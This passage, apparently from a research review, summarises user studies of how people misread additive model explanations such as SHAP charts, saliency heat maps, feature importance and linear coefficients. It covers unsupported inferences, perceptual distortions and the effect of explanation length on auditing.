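Question 6 offered four answers: the predicted price will increase, decrease, or stay the same, or "You cannot tell". "You cannot tell" is correct, because a SHAP contribution describes a feature's present value, not the effect of changing it. Yet 91 per cent of participants chose an increase or a decrease, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

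Readers might make this mistake for two reasons. They might treat the sign of a contribution as a direction, so that a positive bar means that more of the feature raises the price. Or they might ignore the chart and rely on the common knowledge that more crime tends to make houses cheaper. Collaris and colleagues consider this second explanation likely.

Following the sign of a contribution and relying on common sense can lead to opposite answers. Suppose a house is in an area with very little crime. The low crime rate probably makes the predicted price higher than average, so its contribution is positive. A reader who follows the sign would conclude that more crime would raise the price, while a reader who relies on common sense would expect the price to fall. The second answer may well be right about houses, and may even be right about the model, but it doesn't come from the explanation.

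The 91 per cent figure does not show how many people took each route. For an auditor, relying on common sense could be the more serious error. Part of an auditor's job is to find where a model departs from what a sensible person would expect, for example by rating houses near a busy road more highly. An auditor who fills gaps in a chart with common sense would assume that such behaviour is absent.

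Earlier research by Collaris and others found that data scientists, too, can expect contributions to answer this kind of question.

### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

The what-if question was one item in a study of charts. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) made errors of this kind the main subject of *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They studied whether people can tell what an explanation leaves out as well as what it contains.

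The study's 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79 per cent reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw explanations of a model that classified people as having a high or low risk of a chronic disease. For about half of the participants, the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features in log-odds. For the others, it was a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Because both models are simple, the researchers could be sure the explanations were accurate, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the format.

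Each participant saw four types of explanation:

- The model architecture was the model itself, either the drawn tree or the regression equation with a table of coefficients.
- Feature importance was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall. For the regression, the bars came from the absolute values of the coefficients, so they had no signs.
- The decision surface was a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed.
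- The counterfactual was a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse a person's prediction. One told a high-risk person that a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29 would have led to a low-risk result.

A reader could easily confuse the feature importance bars with a chart of SHAP contributions, but the bars describe the whole model rather than one case.

For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement. The second was relevant but required information the explanation didn't give, so the correct answer was "impossible to infer". For the feature importance bars, one such statement was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars had no signs, so participants could not tell from them whether a higher value raises or lowers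 the risk.

People were much better at the first kind of statement. They judged 85 per cent correctly with the decision surface, 68 per cent with feature importance, 53 per cent with counterfactuals and 50 per cent with the model architecture. They did worst with the architecture even though it contained everything needed to work out any prediction. In principle, a reader can do all five reading tasks with a linear model and its coefficients, but many people evidently do not manage even one of them from an equation and a table.

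Most people misjudged statements that went beyond the explanation. Their accuracy on these statements was highest with counterfactuals, at only 39 per cent. Each participant judged eight statements, and the correct answer to four of them was "cannot infer", but people gave that answer only 1.9 times on average. Even if they had been right every time, they would have recognised fewer than half of the unsupported statements.

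When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered incorrectly, but when it did not, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than people who saw that they could not draw one. This reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and the model architecture, but not for the other two types. Auditors therefore cannot use how certain they feel to separate sound conclusions from unsound ones.

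Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. People understood feature importance and decision surface explanations best and rated them easiest to understand, but they were worse at noticing what was missing from them than from counterfactuals. The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from the comparison with counterfactuals. Neither format led to significantly more errors on unsupported statements than the model architecture, which people found hardest to understand. Each type of explanation was also tested with its own statements, so some of the differences could be due to wording. Participants who understood more of what the explanations contained were neither more nor less likely to recognise what was missing.

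Understanding a chart's contents does not seem to protect a reader from over-interpreting it. A participant could read every bar correctly and still invent a direction for that feature's effect. Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a decision surface with a chart of feature importance, but they did not test this.

### Colour, word length and neighbouring words

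In both studies, people drew wrong conclusions from charts whose bars they could see clearly. When an explanation covers text, people may misjudge the size of a contribution before they draw any conclusion from it. Software for text models often shows contributions as a heat map, in which a deeper colour behind a word means the word mattered more to the prediction.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked 50 people to read 150 short reviews with words shaded in red and, for each review, to rate how important one word was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so they had no connection with a word's meaning, length or position. Someone who judged by colour alone would have given a long word and a short word of the same shade the same rating.

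Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other things affected them too. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers think the initial rise happened because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings drifted upwards as people worked through the reviews. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings than their colour warranted, as if people were partly rating how important the word would be to them. One participant noticed that a full stop was red but was unsure why it would be important, and gave it a 3.

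Ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, and some participants wrote that they had compared the shades with one another. Comparing shades is a sensible way to rank words but a poor way to add up their contributions, because a sum requires the amount each shade represents, and a shade's rank doesn't give that amount.

A second experiment repeated the test with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a model that supposedly checked facts. It confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice, but not the effect of rank. A third experiment used contributions from a real model, calculated with integrated gradients, and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people. Word length and rank affected these ratings, but sentence length and practice did not. Only the effect of word length appeared in all three experiments.

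The third experiment also compared the heat map with two alternatives. One showed a bar above each word, with all bars the same width. This removed the effect of word length, as one would expect if the size of the coloured box had caused it. The other was a heat map with colours adjusted to cancel the distortions found in the first experiment. It removed the drift over time but replaced the effect of word length with a different one. Neither alternative corrected most of the other distortions. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to one another, because each bar had a fixed top and bottom, but the effect of rank remained.

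Neighbouring words can also change how important a word seems. If a heat map shades "New" heavily and "York" lightly, a reader may well treat "New York" as one unit and give "York" some of the importance of "New". Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested this with 100 participants and 150 Wikipedia sentences. In the first of two experiments, which used random shades, participants rated a word closer to the importance of the word on its left if both belonged to the same phrase, at least when the rated word had a moderate shade. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a heavily shaded one.

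The second experiment used real SHAP values, and neighbouring words again affected the ratings. Within a phrase, the influence this time came from the word on the right, and it could either pull a rating closer or push it away. The researchers suspect that the results differed because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related to each other, unlike random shades. Some of the effects in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings, but they don't give designers a rule for correcting the effect. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as proof that the effect exists in one common setting.

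Both studies measured ratings, and no rating on a seven-point scale is objectively correct for a given shade of red. They show that people rate identical shades differently for reasons unrelated to the model. Neither study addressed whether these shifts are large enough to change what someone predicts about a model.

### Which outcome counts as positive?

The sign of a contribution depends on the outcome the chart describes. Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant qualifies for a loan, and a steady job raises it by 5 percentage points. A chart of eligibility would show +5 for the job, while a chart of rejection would show -5. The charts contain the same information, but a reader of the second has to work out that a lower chance of rejection is good for the applicant.

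Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, compared ways of framing feature contributions for loan applications and music recommendations. Participants found contributions easier to understand when the chart described the outcome they would want, even when the model's prediction was unfavourable. A rejected applicant would therefore find it easier to read how each feature affected eligibility than how it affected rejection.

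The researchers also tried adding a text label to each contribution, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility". With labels, the framing of the chart no longer mattered, although labels about the welcome outcome still worked better than labels about the unwelcome one. Readers of a labelled chart don't have to work out what each sign refers to.

These findings may partly explain why people did badly on the sign questions about house prices. A higher price is good for a seller but bad for a buyer, so neither direction is obviously the good one. Hadash and colleagues also asked participants how understandable they found the explanations, which measures perceived understanding. Their results are a reason to label signs clearly, but they don't show that readers with labels make fewer mistakes.

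### Arithmetic, perception and unwarranted inference

The errors in these studies fall into three kinds, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. It is weakest for arithmetic errors, even though these are the ones we would expect from the psychology of averaging and counting. Participants had to combine contributions only in the house-price experiments, and some of those questions tested more than addition. Collaris and colleagues also report only whether answers were right, so we can't tell whether people averaged, counted signs or misread a bar. A multiple-choice question about contributions of +12 and +6 could help show which method people used by offering 18 for adding, 9 for averaging and 12 for looking only at the larger one.

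The evidence for errors of perception is firmer but covers a narrow range of displays. Word length affected ratings in all three experiments by Schuff and colleagues and in both by Jacovi and colleagues, across two languages and several sources of contributions. But all five used coloured text, and a designer can remove the effect by drawing bars, so an auditor reading a bar chart of income and debts has little reason to worry about it. Readers' tendency to judge contributions relative to their neighbours could be a wider problem, since it persisted when bars replaced the colours.

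The evidence is strongest that readers draw conclusions the charts don't support. Two research teams, using different models and explanations, gave people an explicit option to say that the explanation didn't contain the answer, but most people in both studies didn't choose it. These errors were also large, while the perceptual distortions were small compared with the effect of colour.

Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues saw "cannot infer" beside every statement, but even the least confident quarter chose it only about twice in eight. They may have expected every quiz question to have an answer, much as people assume that whatever someone tells them is relevant, according to the conversational account of the dilution effect. If so, a warning that some questions have no answer might reduce the error rate, although the "cannot infer" option already suggested that some might not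 have one. Auditors are also likely to expect an answer, because they open a chart to answer a question. Someone who wants to know what would happen if an applicant's income rose will look for the income bar and find a number there, with no "You cannot tell" option beside it.

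## Do trained readers do better than lay readers?

Most of the people who misread the charts of house prices and disease risk had no professional training in machine learning. Studies of data scientists only partly support the idea that auditors, as professionals, would do better. More experienced data scientists find information in charts more accurately and are slower to approve a model, but many can't say what the numbers in a chart measure.

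A trained reader may know about machine learning, the explanation method, or the field the model is used in, such as medicine or lending. These don't always go together, so a credit analyst may know a lot about debt without knowing what Shapley values are.

### Looking for planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work. They built such problems into 1994 US census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company then explored the data and a model. Six of them used a GAM with its curves, and five used SHAP charts of a more complex model made of many decision trees. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

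| Problem | Noticed by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education entered as two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

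The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing, but participants still caught only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Their confidence that they understood the charts averaged 5.6 out of 7. They did best on the last two problems, and spotting those arguably depends more on general good sense about data than on close reading of a chart.

The duplicated education feature gives the model the same information twice, so the credit can be split between two rows, and each row looks less important than education is. A reader has to recognise that the rows belong together and add them.

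The false ages produced a spike at age 38 in the charts. One participant saw the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense anyway. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and reported complete confidence. But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so their agreement wasn't evidence that the ages were right.

Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed the software showed them for a reason. Another was more critical and asked about the force plot, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" The sessions show that trained people make these mistakes, but with only 11 participants and no lay group, they can't show whether trained people make fewer of them than lay readers do.

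### What do the numbers measure?

Kaur and colleagues followed the sessions with a survey of 197 people who had some experience of machine learning. They used the same data and models, and asked people to describe the charts' axes. For charts explaining one person's prediction, only 5.6 per cent accurately described the axis that showed the contributions. Another 16.4 per cent were partly right, 23.4 per cent just repeated the axis title, and 54.6 per cent didn't understand the chart. This last group often mistook the contributions for the model's predictions or for the true outcomes. Someone who read the hospital chart that way would think the +12 for age was a risk score of 12.

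For charts that summarised the whole model, 1.9 per cent of participants described the axis accurately. Many tools make these charts by averaging the absolute size of each feature's contributions over the training data. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues call such summaries makeshift, because methods that explain single predictions were not designed to describe a whole model.

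A person can pick out the longest bar without being able to say what its length measures. The survey also had four multiple-choice questions that tested this easier skill, such as which feature was the third most important. People who used the GAM scored higher on these questions than people who used SHAP, and reported more confidence and less mental effort. However, the two tools explained different models, and Nori and Jenkins, who worked on the study, had also helped create the GAM software.

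People did better on these four questions if machine learning was a larger part of their daily work and if they had used it for longer. Self-reported familiarity with explanation tools such as SHAP made no significant difference after the researchers accounted for experience with machine learning.

People's confidence in their understanding was a fairly good guide to their accuracy here, with a correlation of 0.49. This doesn't contradict Xuan and colleagues' finding that confidence misled people about statements an explanation could not settle, because the charts contained the answers to all four survey questions.

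### Slopes and contributions

Even data scientists can confuse a feature's coefficient with its contribution. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology interviewed data scientists about what they expected from "feature importance". Cursor, the university's news magazine, reported the results in *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*.

The term "feature importance" covers two kinds of method. A gradient-based method makes a tiny change to a feature and measures how much the prediction changes. An ablation-based method removes the feature, for example by replacing a person's age with every other possible age, and measures the average change in the prediction. Many of the data scientists expected something that their method didn't provide, and some thought that feature importance combined the two. Weerts said that even some researchers who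 work on explanations treat the two kinds of method as the same thing.

SHAP calculates a feature's contribution by ablation. A data scientist who treats that contribution as a gradient therefore makes the same mistake as the house-price readers who thought they could tell how the prediction would change if a feature's value rose.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert who had read a tutorial on SHAP but was still not sure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. Others couldn't work out how the software calculated the values and went back to methods they knew.

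Mathematical training doesn't remove the difficulty either. Moreira Cunha and Barbosa (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values*, recruited people with a background in mathematics or statistics and at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning. Participants classified cases from a data set without explanations, then again with SHAP charts. The charts could confuse even these participants. The round with charts always came second, when practice could have helped, so the design favoured SHAP if anything.

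### Novices and experts on the same questions

Naqvi and colleagues compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Everyone explored a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with SHAP charts and a tutorial, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions. They could use SHAP or any other method. The novices got 80.9 per cent right and the experts 74.2 per cent. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7 on average.

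The gap is less than one question in ten. Scores within each group varied so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, so the result doesn't show that novices read better. It is, however, evidence against a large expert advantage on questions like these. The published averages combine questions ranging from recognising types of chart to what-if reasoning, so they could hide an advantage on one kind of question.

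Novices spent more of the session on the tutorial than experts did, asked about colours and axes, and returned to the charts before answering. Experts tended to study one representative chart and skim the rest. They formed hypotheses about the data first, and many wrote their own code to check them. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' higher scores to how they worked rather than to ability.

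Because the novices paid close attention, they relied heavily on SHAP. They treated its charts as the truth about the data and seldom checked them against anything else. One novice recalled from a chart that men were more likely to survive than women, when the reverse was true, and used this to judge another case.

The experts made a different mistake. Several saw signs that the model had learned from unusual cases and blamed SHAP instead of the data or the model. Only two distinguished the explanation from the problem it had revealed. This mistake would be serious in an audit, because an auditor who sees a strange contribution and concludes that the explanation is unreliable may dismiss evidence that the model is at fault.

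### Does experience make readers more careful?

Kaur and colleagues tested whether people evaluate explanations or merely accept them. They showed about half of their survey participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few voiced suspicion of the data, the model or the tool. They also rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did.

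One person who saw the rearranged charts wrote that a college education, a full-time job, marriage and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Across the whole survey, only 18.3 per cent of people rated the model's readiness low and 14.2 per cent were neutral, although every version was trained on faulty data.

More experienced participants tended to be more cautious. People who had used machine learning for longer, and people who read the charts more accurately, gave lower readiness ratings. The more experienced were also less confident that the models and explanations were reasonable, though these correlations were weak (-0.27 and -0.17). Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance. Some participants didn't fit the pattern. One with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried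 about the spike in the late thirties.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found the same pattern among people without expertise. It tested six kinds of explanation, including SHAP and LIME charts, on biased models. The more participants understood, the less they trusted the models. Understanding may therefore matter more than professional experience.

Lower trust was the right response in both studies because the models were biased or had learned from faulty data. But a reader who distrusted every model would have responded the same way. To distinguish good judgment from general suspicion, researchers would have to include a sound model and see whether experienced readers approve it.

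### Knowing the subject

Someone who knows the subject can recognise a pattern that shouldn't be there. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one participant noticed that marital status was the strongest predictor of income and asked whether a lender should approve loans for married people but not single people. Nothing in the chart marks marital status as a problem, so the reader has to know how people would use the model.

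Readers can use the same knowledge to explain almost anything. Another participant approved of the model's higher scores for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. In the Titanic study, a novice found it obvious that passengers with expensive tickets survived, reasoning that they probably had more lifeboats. Neither reader had learned from the chart why the model behaved as it did.

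The hospital chart gives blood pressure a contribution of -8. If the patient's blood pressure were dangerously high, a doctor reading the chart might suspect an error in the data, or might reason that such patients get closer follow-up and so return to hospital less often. That reasoning could be correct, but it could also stop the doctor from checking for an error.

Someone can know the rules that explanations have to satisfy without being able to read the explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their opinions of a SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". One thought it made the model understandable, while two thought it could mislead. Some also thought that a customer who wanted to contest a decision could use the chart to see where to ask further questions, even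 without fully understanding it. These opinions measure perceived understanding, not whether the experts could read the chart correctly.

### Who counts as an expert?

Naqvi and colleagues found that expertise is hard to measure. In their first round of recruitment, 400 people scored highly on a test of AI literacy, but interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study, so the researchers started again. They also dropped a questionnaire in which people rated their own AI literacy, because almost everyone gave themselves high marks. This is a reason for caution about the slight negative link that Collaris and colleagues found between self-reported AI knowledge and correct answers in the house-price experiments.

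In the second round, participants who scored 67 per cent or more on a test were supposed to count as experts, but the researchers could overrule the score after an interview. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above that threshold, and one of the 12 experts had scored below it. The two groups were less distinct than the labels "novice" and "expert" suggest, though the interviews may well have been a better guide than the test. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and half of the experts had less than 18 months of job experience.

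None of these studies tested professional auditors. Data scientists usually want to build a model that works, while auditors look for reasons it might not, and that difference could matter as much as technical knowledge. None of the studies gave subject experts, machine-learning experts and lay people the same chart and asked for the combined effect of two features. Until a study does this, there is no good reason to assume that auditors avoid the errors lay readers make.

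## What happens as the number of features grows?

The hospital chart has only four contributions, but many real models use dozens of features. As an explanation gets longer, readers have to find more features in the case and do more arithmetic. They also have to look past more detail to notice anything odd about the case. A calculator would help only with the arithmetic, so it matters where the errors come from.

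### Two coefficients or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Some people's model used only the bathrooms and floor area, while others' used all eight facts. Within each group, some people saw the model's coefficients and others saw only which features it used and its predicted price.

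The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. It therefore prices an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet at $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature model keeps the same amounts for bathrooms and square feet, and the same $260,000 subtraction, but adds six more terms. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in how the model looked to them.

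The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments, a test of forward simulation. As the researchers expected, people who saw two coefficients made the smallest errors. An unplanned analysis showed that people who saw all eight made the largest. The gap between these two groups' errors was $129,000, more than a tenth of the average selling price of $1.2 million.

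In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) give test statistics from which one can estimate roughly where the other two groups fell:

| Model | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | Smallest average error | About $75,000 larger |
| Eight features | $129,000 larger | About $110,000 larger |

Seeing the coefficients helped a lot when there were two, but it seems to have hurt slightly when there were eight. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York's prices had confused participants. The same groups did best and worst as in the first.

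People who saw eight coefficients had all the information that the two-coefficient group had. They could even have ignored the six extra terms, which together never changed the price of an ordinary test apartment by more than about $75,000. If they had used only the bathrooms, the floor area and the fixed $260,000, they would have got the rounded prediction right every time. But they had no way of knowing this, and the six extra numbers evidently made the task harder.

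Being able to simulate the model did not make people rely on it more. In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to follow the model, because its predictions were more accurate than their final estimates.

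### How much of the problem is arithmetic?

Participants in the apartment experiments had to decide for themselves how to use the coefficients. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) instead gave people a worksheet, so they only had to follow the steps. Each of 1,000 participants worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

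For the logistic regression, participants used a worksheet to multiply each input by its coefficient, add up the results and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. If the number was above 0.5, the answer was yes. Participants then said what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no spaces for redoing them.

| Model | Original case | Changed case | Both |
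|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% correct | 77% correct | 64% correct |
| Logistic regression | 64% correct | 62% correct | 46% correct |
| Neural network | 60% correct | 54% correct | 36% correct |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so 64 per cent is a poor result for a sum with its steps written out. If everyone who could not do the sum guessed, only about 27 per cent of participants worked out the answer. The models had no more than five features, and the inputs had meaningless names such as "a" and "b", so participants could not use common sense instead.

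Adding was probably easier than converting the total, which required people to raise 2.7 to a negative power. The worksheet suggested typing the formula into a search engine. People could have skipped the conversion, because any total above zero gives a yes. If a chart shows contributions in points or dollars, the reader doesn't have to multiply or convert anything.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model on each case. In one decision tree, a case that took a short path needed 17 operations, while another case needed 32. They conclude that people take longer and make more mistakes as this count rises. The increase in time was clear on both questions, but the fall in accuracy was clear only for decision trees. Logistic regression showed no clear trend, perhaps because the models were all short. The researchers had planned to include data with ten features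 but dropped it when a pilot study showed how long people were taking.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people struggle with even a short weighted sum, but it doesn't show how quickly they get worse as the sum grows. Participants could not reliably work out the outputs of the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations. But a neural network feeds the results of several sums into further sums, so it isn't simply a longer sum. Slack and colleagues note that they had no other kind of model that large to compare with the networks.

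### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit the large coefficient for bathrooms. The two-feature model prices it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 - $260,000, or about $1.5 million. More than $1 million of that comes from the bathrooms, but someone with one bedroom has little use for two of them, so a careful person would estimate a much lower price.

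People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not, although the researchers had expected the coefficients to help people catch this mistake. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average. The second experiment had the same result.

A milder test used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the models priced at $1.1 million and $1.2 million. In both experiments, people who saw coefficients estimated its price less accurately than people who did not, and people with no model did best.

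Seeing even two coefficients made the mistake harder to catch, so the explanation's length is not the only problem. Using eight features instead of two had no significant effect on people's estimates for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment and only a weak effect in the second.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a third experiment with 1,000 new people, and this time those who saw the coefficients were as good at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment as those who did not. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw the model, then went through the apartments again with its predictions and revised their estimates. On average, people in each group moved between 55 and 64 per cent of the way towards the model's price.

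One reason the researchers suggest for the change is that a screen full of coefficients draws attention away from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each apartment without that distraction, so they had a better chance of noticing the bathrooms.

The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the coefficients could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so they had a very high number in front of them. The others tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate of the price instead.

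In the fourth experiment, 800 new participants used only the two-feature model and no longer guessed its predictions. They priced the three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For these apartments, half of the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who didn't see them. With the message, both groups marked the prices down further and did not differ significantly.

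The harm appeared even though people no longer had their own guess of the model's price to anchor on, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. The message's effect is consistent with people having overlooked the bathrooms, but it doesn't prove that the coefficients distracted them. People may instead have noticed the three bathrooms but accepted the price because they could see a rule that justified it. The message would correct that error too, since it told them the layout should affect their estimate. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

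A warning like this requires software that can recognise an unusual case. The software could flag rare combinations of features, but an auditor may be looking for faults that nobody has thought to flag. Asking auditors to judge a case before they see the model's explanation might help with those faults too, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test this change separately from the others in their third experiment.

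Coefficients could help auditors work out where a model will fail, even if they hinder someone pricing one apartment, so these results don't mean that auditors should avoid them. The researchers could invent the three-bathroom apartment because they saw that the model added $350,000 to its predicted price for every extra bathroom, regardless of the apartment's other features.

### Finding the features

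In the apartment experiments, the features were facts printed on the screen, but when an explanation uses concepts in a photograph, the reader has to find them first. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with 125 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The explanations were for a model that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and streets. Each explanation was a linear combination of concepts, so a bed in the photograph might add to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa might subtract from it.

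Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked those they could see. The software added up the coefficients of the ticked concepts to give a score for each of four possible scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts and based their choices on ten photographs that the model had assigned to each scene.

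| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Ten example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Recognition is the share of the concepts present in the photograph that people ticked. It fell as the list grew, but length may not be the only reason, because the longer lists included concepts such as buckets and spotlights, which are harder to spot than a wall or the sky. The measure also doesn't count false alarms, so someone who ticked every box would score 100 per cent.

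Prediction accuracy hardly changed. For the groups with concepts, the researchers calculated accuracy from the concepts participants ticked, not the scene they chose, and counted a prediction as correct if the model's scene had the highest score. They had also selected photographs for which perfect ticking would always give the right answer, so every wrong prediction was due to concepts that people had missed or ticked by mistake, not arithmetic. The extra concepts in the longer lists probably had small coefficients, so missing them seldom changed which scene came first.

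People shown eight concepts did only 4.8 percentage points better than people shown the example photographs. With 25 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this gap could easily be due to chance.

### Is 32 a ceiling?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This is a reasonable warning to designers, since some existing methods use hundreds, but the experiment did not find a point at which people stop coping. Nobody had to use more than 32 concepts, and people predicted as well with 32 as with 16. Recognition fell mostly between 8 and 16 concepts, which would suggest a lower limit if recognition is the concern.

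The case for 32 concepts is based largely on what people said they wanted. After the task, the researchers showed participants explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, along with a chart showing that longer explanations matched the model's predictions more often. 28 per cent preferred 8 concepts, 33 per cent preferred 16, 21 per cent preferred 32 and 6 per cent preferred 64. Participants were choosing between accuracy and convenience with nothing at stake. The researchers point out that developers looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation, and the same is probably true of auditors.

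The number has nevertheless started to influence the design of explanations. *UFO*, a later paper by the same four researchers (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), cites the experiment as evidence that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32. Its own main experiments use 16. In the cited experiment, however, software did all the adding, and people who had to do the sums themselves might well need a shorter list.

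### Why not drop the small terms?

Showing only the largest terms could make a long explanation easier to read, but it can hide many small terms that together outweigh a large one. Ramaswamy and colleagues print an explanation of a "bedroom" prediction that has 37 concepts. By far the largest coefficient is +4.2 for a bed, followed by -1.5 for a coffee table. Another 14 negative coefficients, each with a magnitude of 0.5 or less, are for things such as a plate, a bowl, a telephone and a fireplace. Together they add up to -4.5, so in a photograph that contained a bed and all 14 things, the small terms would more than cancel the bed. Few photographs would contain them all, but a reader who saw only the top of the list could not tell how much the rest mattered in a particular case.

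Software can keep the displayed contributions adding up to the correct total by combining the small ones in one row. Suppose the hospital's model used 30 more features, each contributing -0.5 to a patient's score. A row reading "30 other features: -15" would show that together they outweigh the +12 for age. But if half contributed +0.5 and half -0.5, the row would show zero, and an auditor would have no reason to look inside it.

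A term that is small in one case may be large in another. A chart of the largest contributions would leave out age for a hospital patient of average age, although age is the largest term for the patient who scores 27.

Another option is to fit a new, shorter explanation instead of deleting rows from a long one. Ramaswamy and colleagues produced their lists of different lengths this way. The remaining coefficients can then change to partly compensate for the missing features, but the shorter explanations still matched the model's predictions less often.

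How much an auditor loses with a short list depends on what the omitted features do. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature model predicted prices almost as accurately as the eight-feature model, and both explained 82 per cent of the variation. In such cases, a developer can use the two-feature model, and its two coefficients are a complete explanation. If the developer keeps the eight-feature model and shows only two coefficients, the explanation is just as easy to read, but an auditor learns nothing about how the other six features affect the price.

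## Do additive explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Additive explanations sometimes help people predict a model's output, but in most experiments the gain is small or absent. The experiments also test different abilities. Some keep the explanation on the screen while people predict, so they can add up the contributions to get the answer. Others show explanations only during practice, so people must apply what they remember to new cases. Auditors need this second ability to predict what a model will do in cases that come without an explanation.

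### Before and after an explanation

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured how well the same people predicted a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

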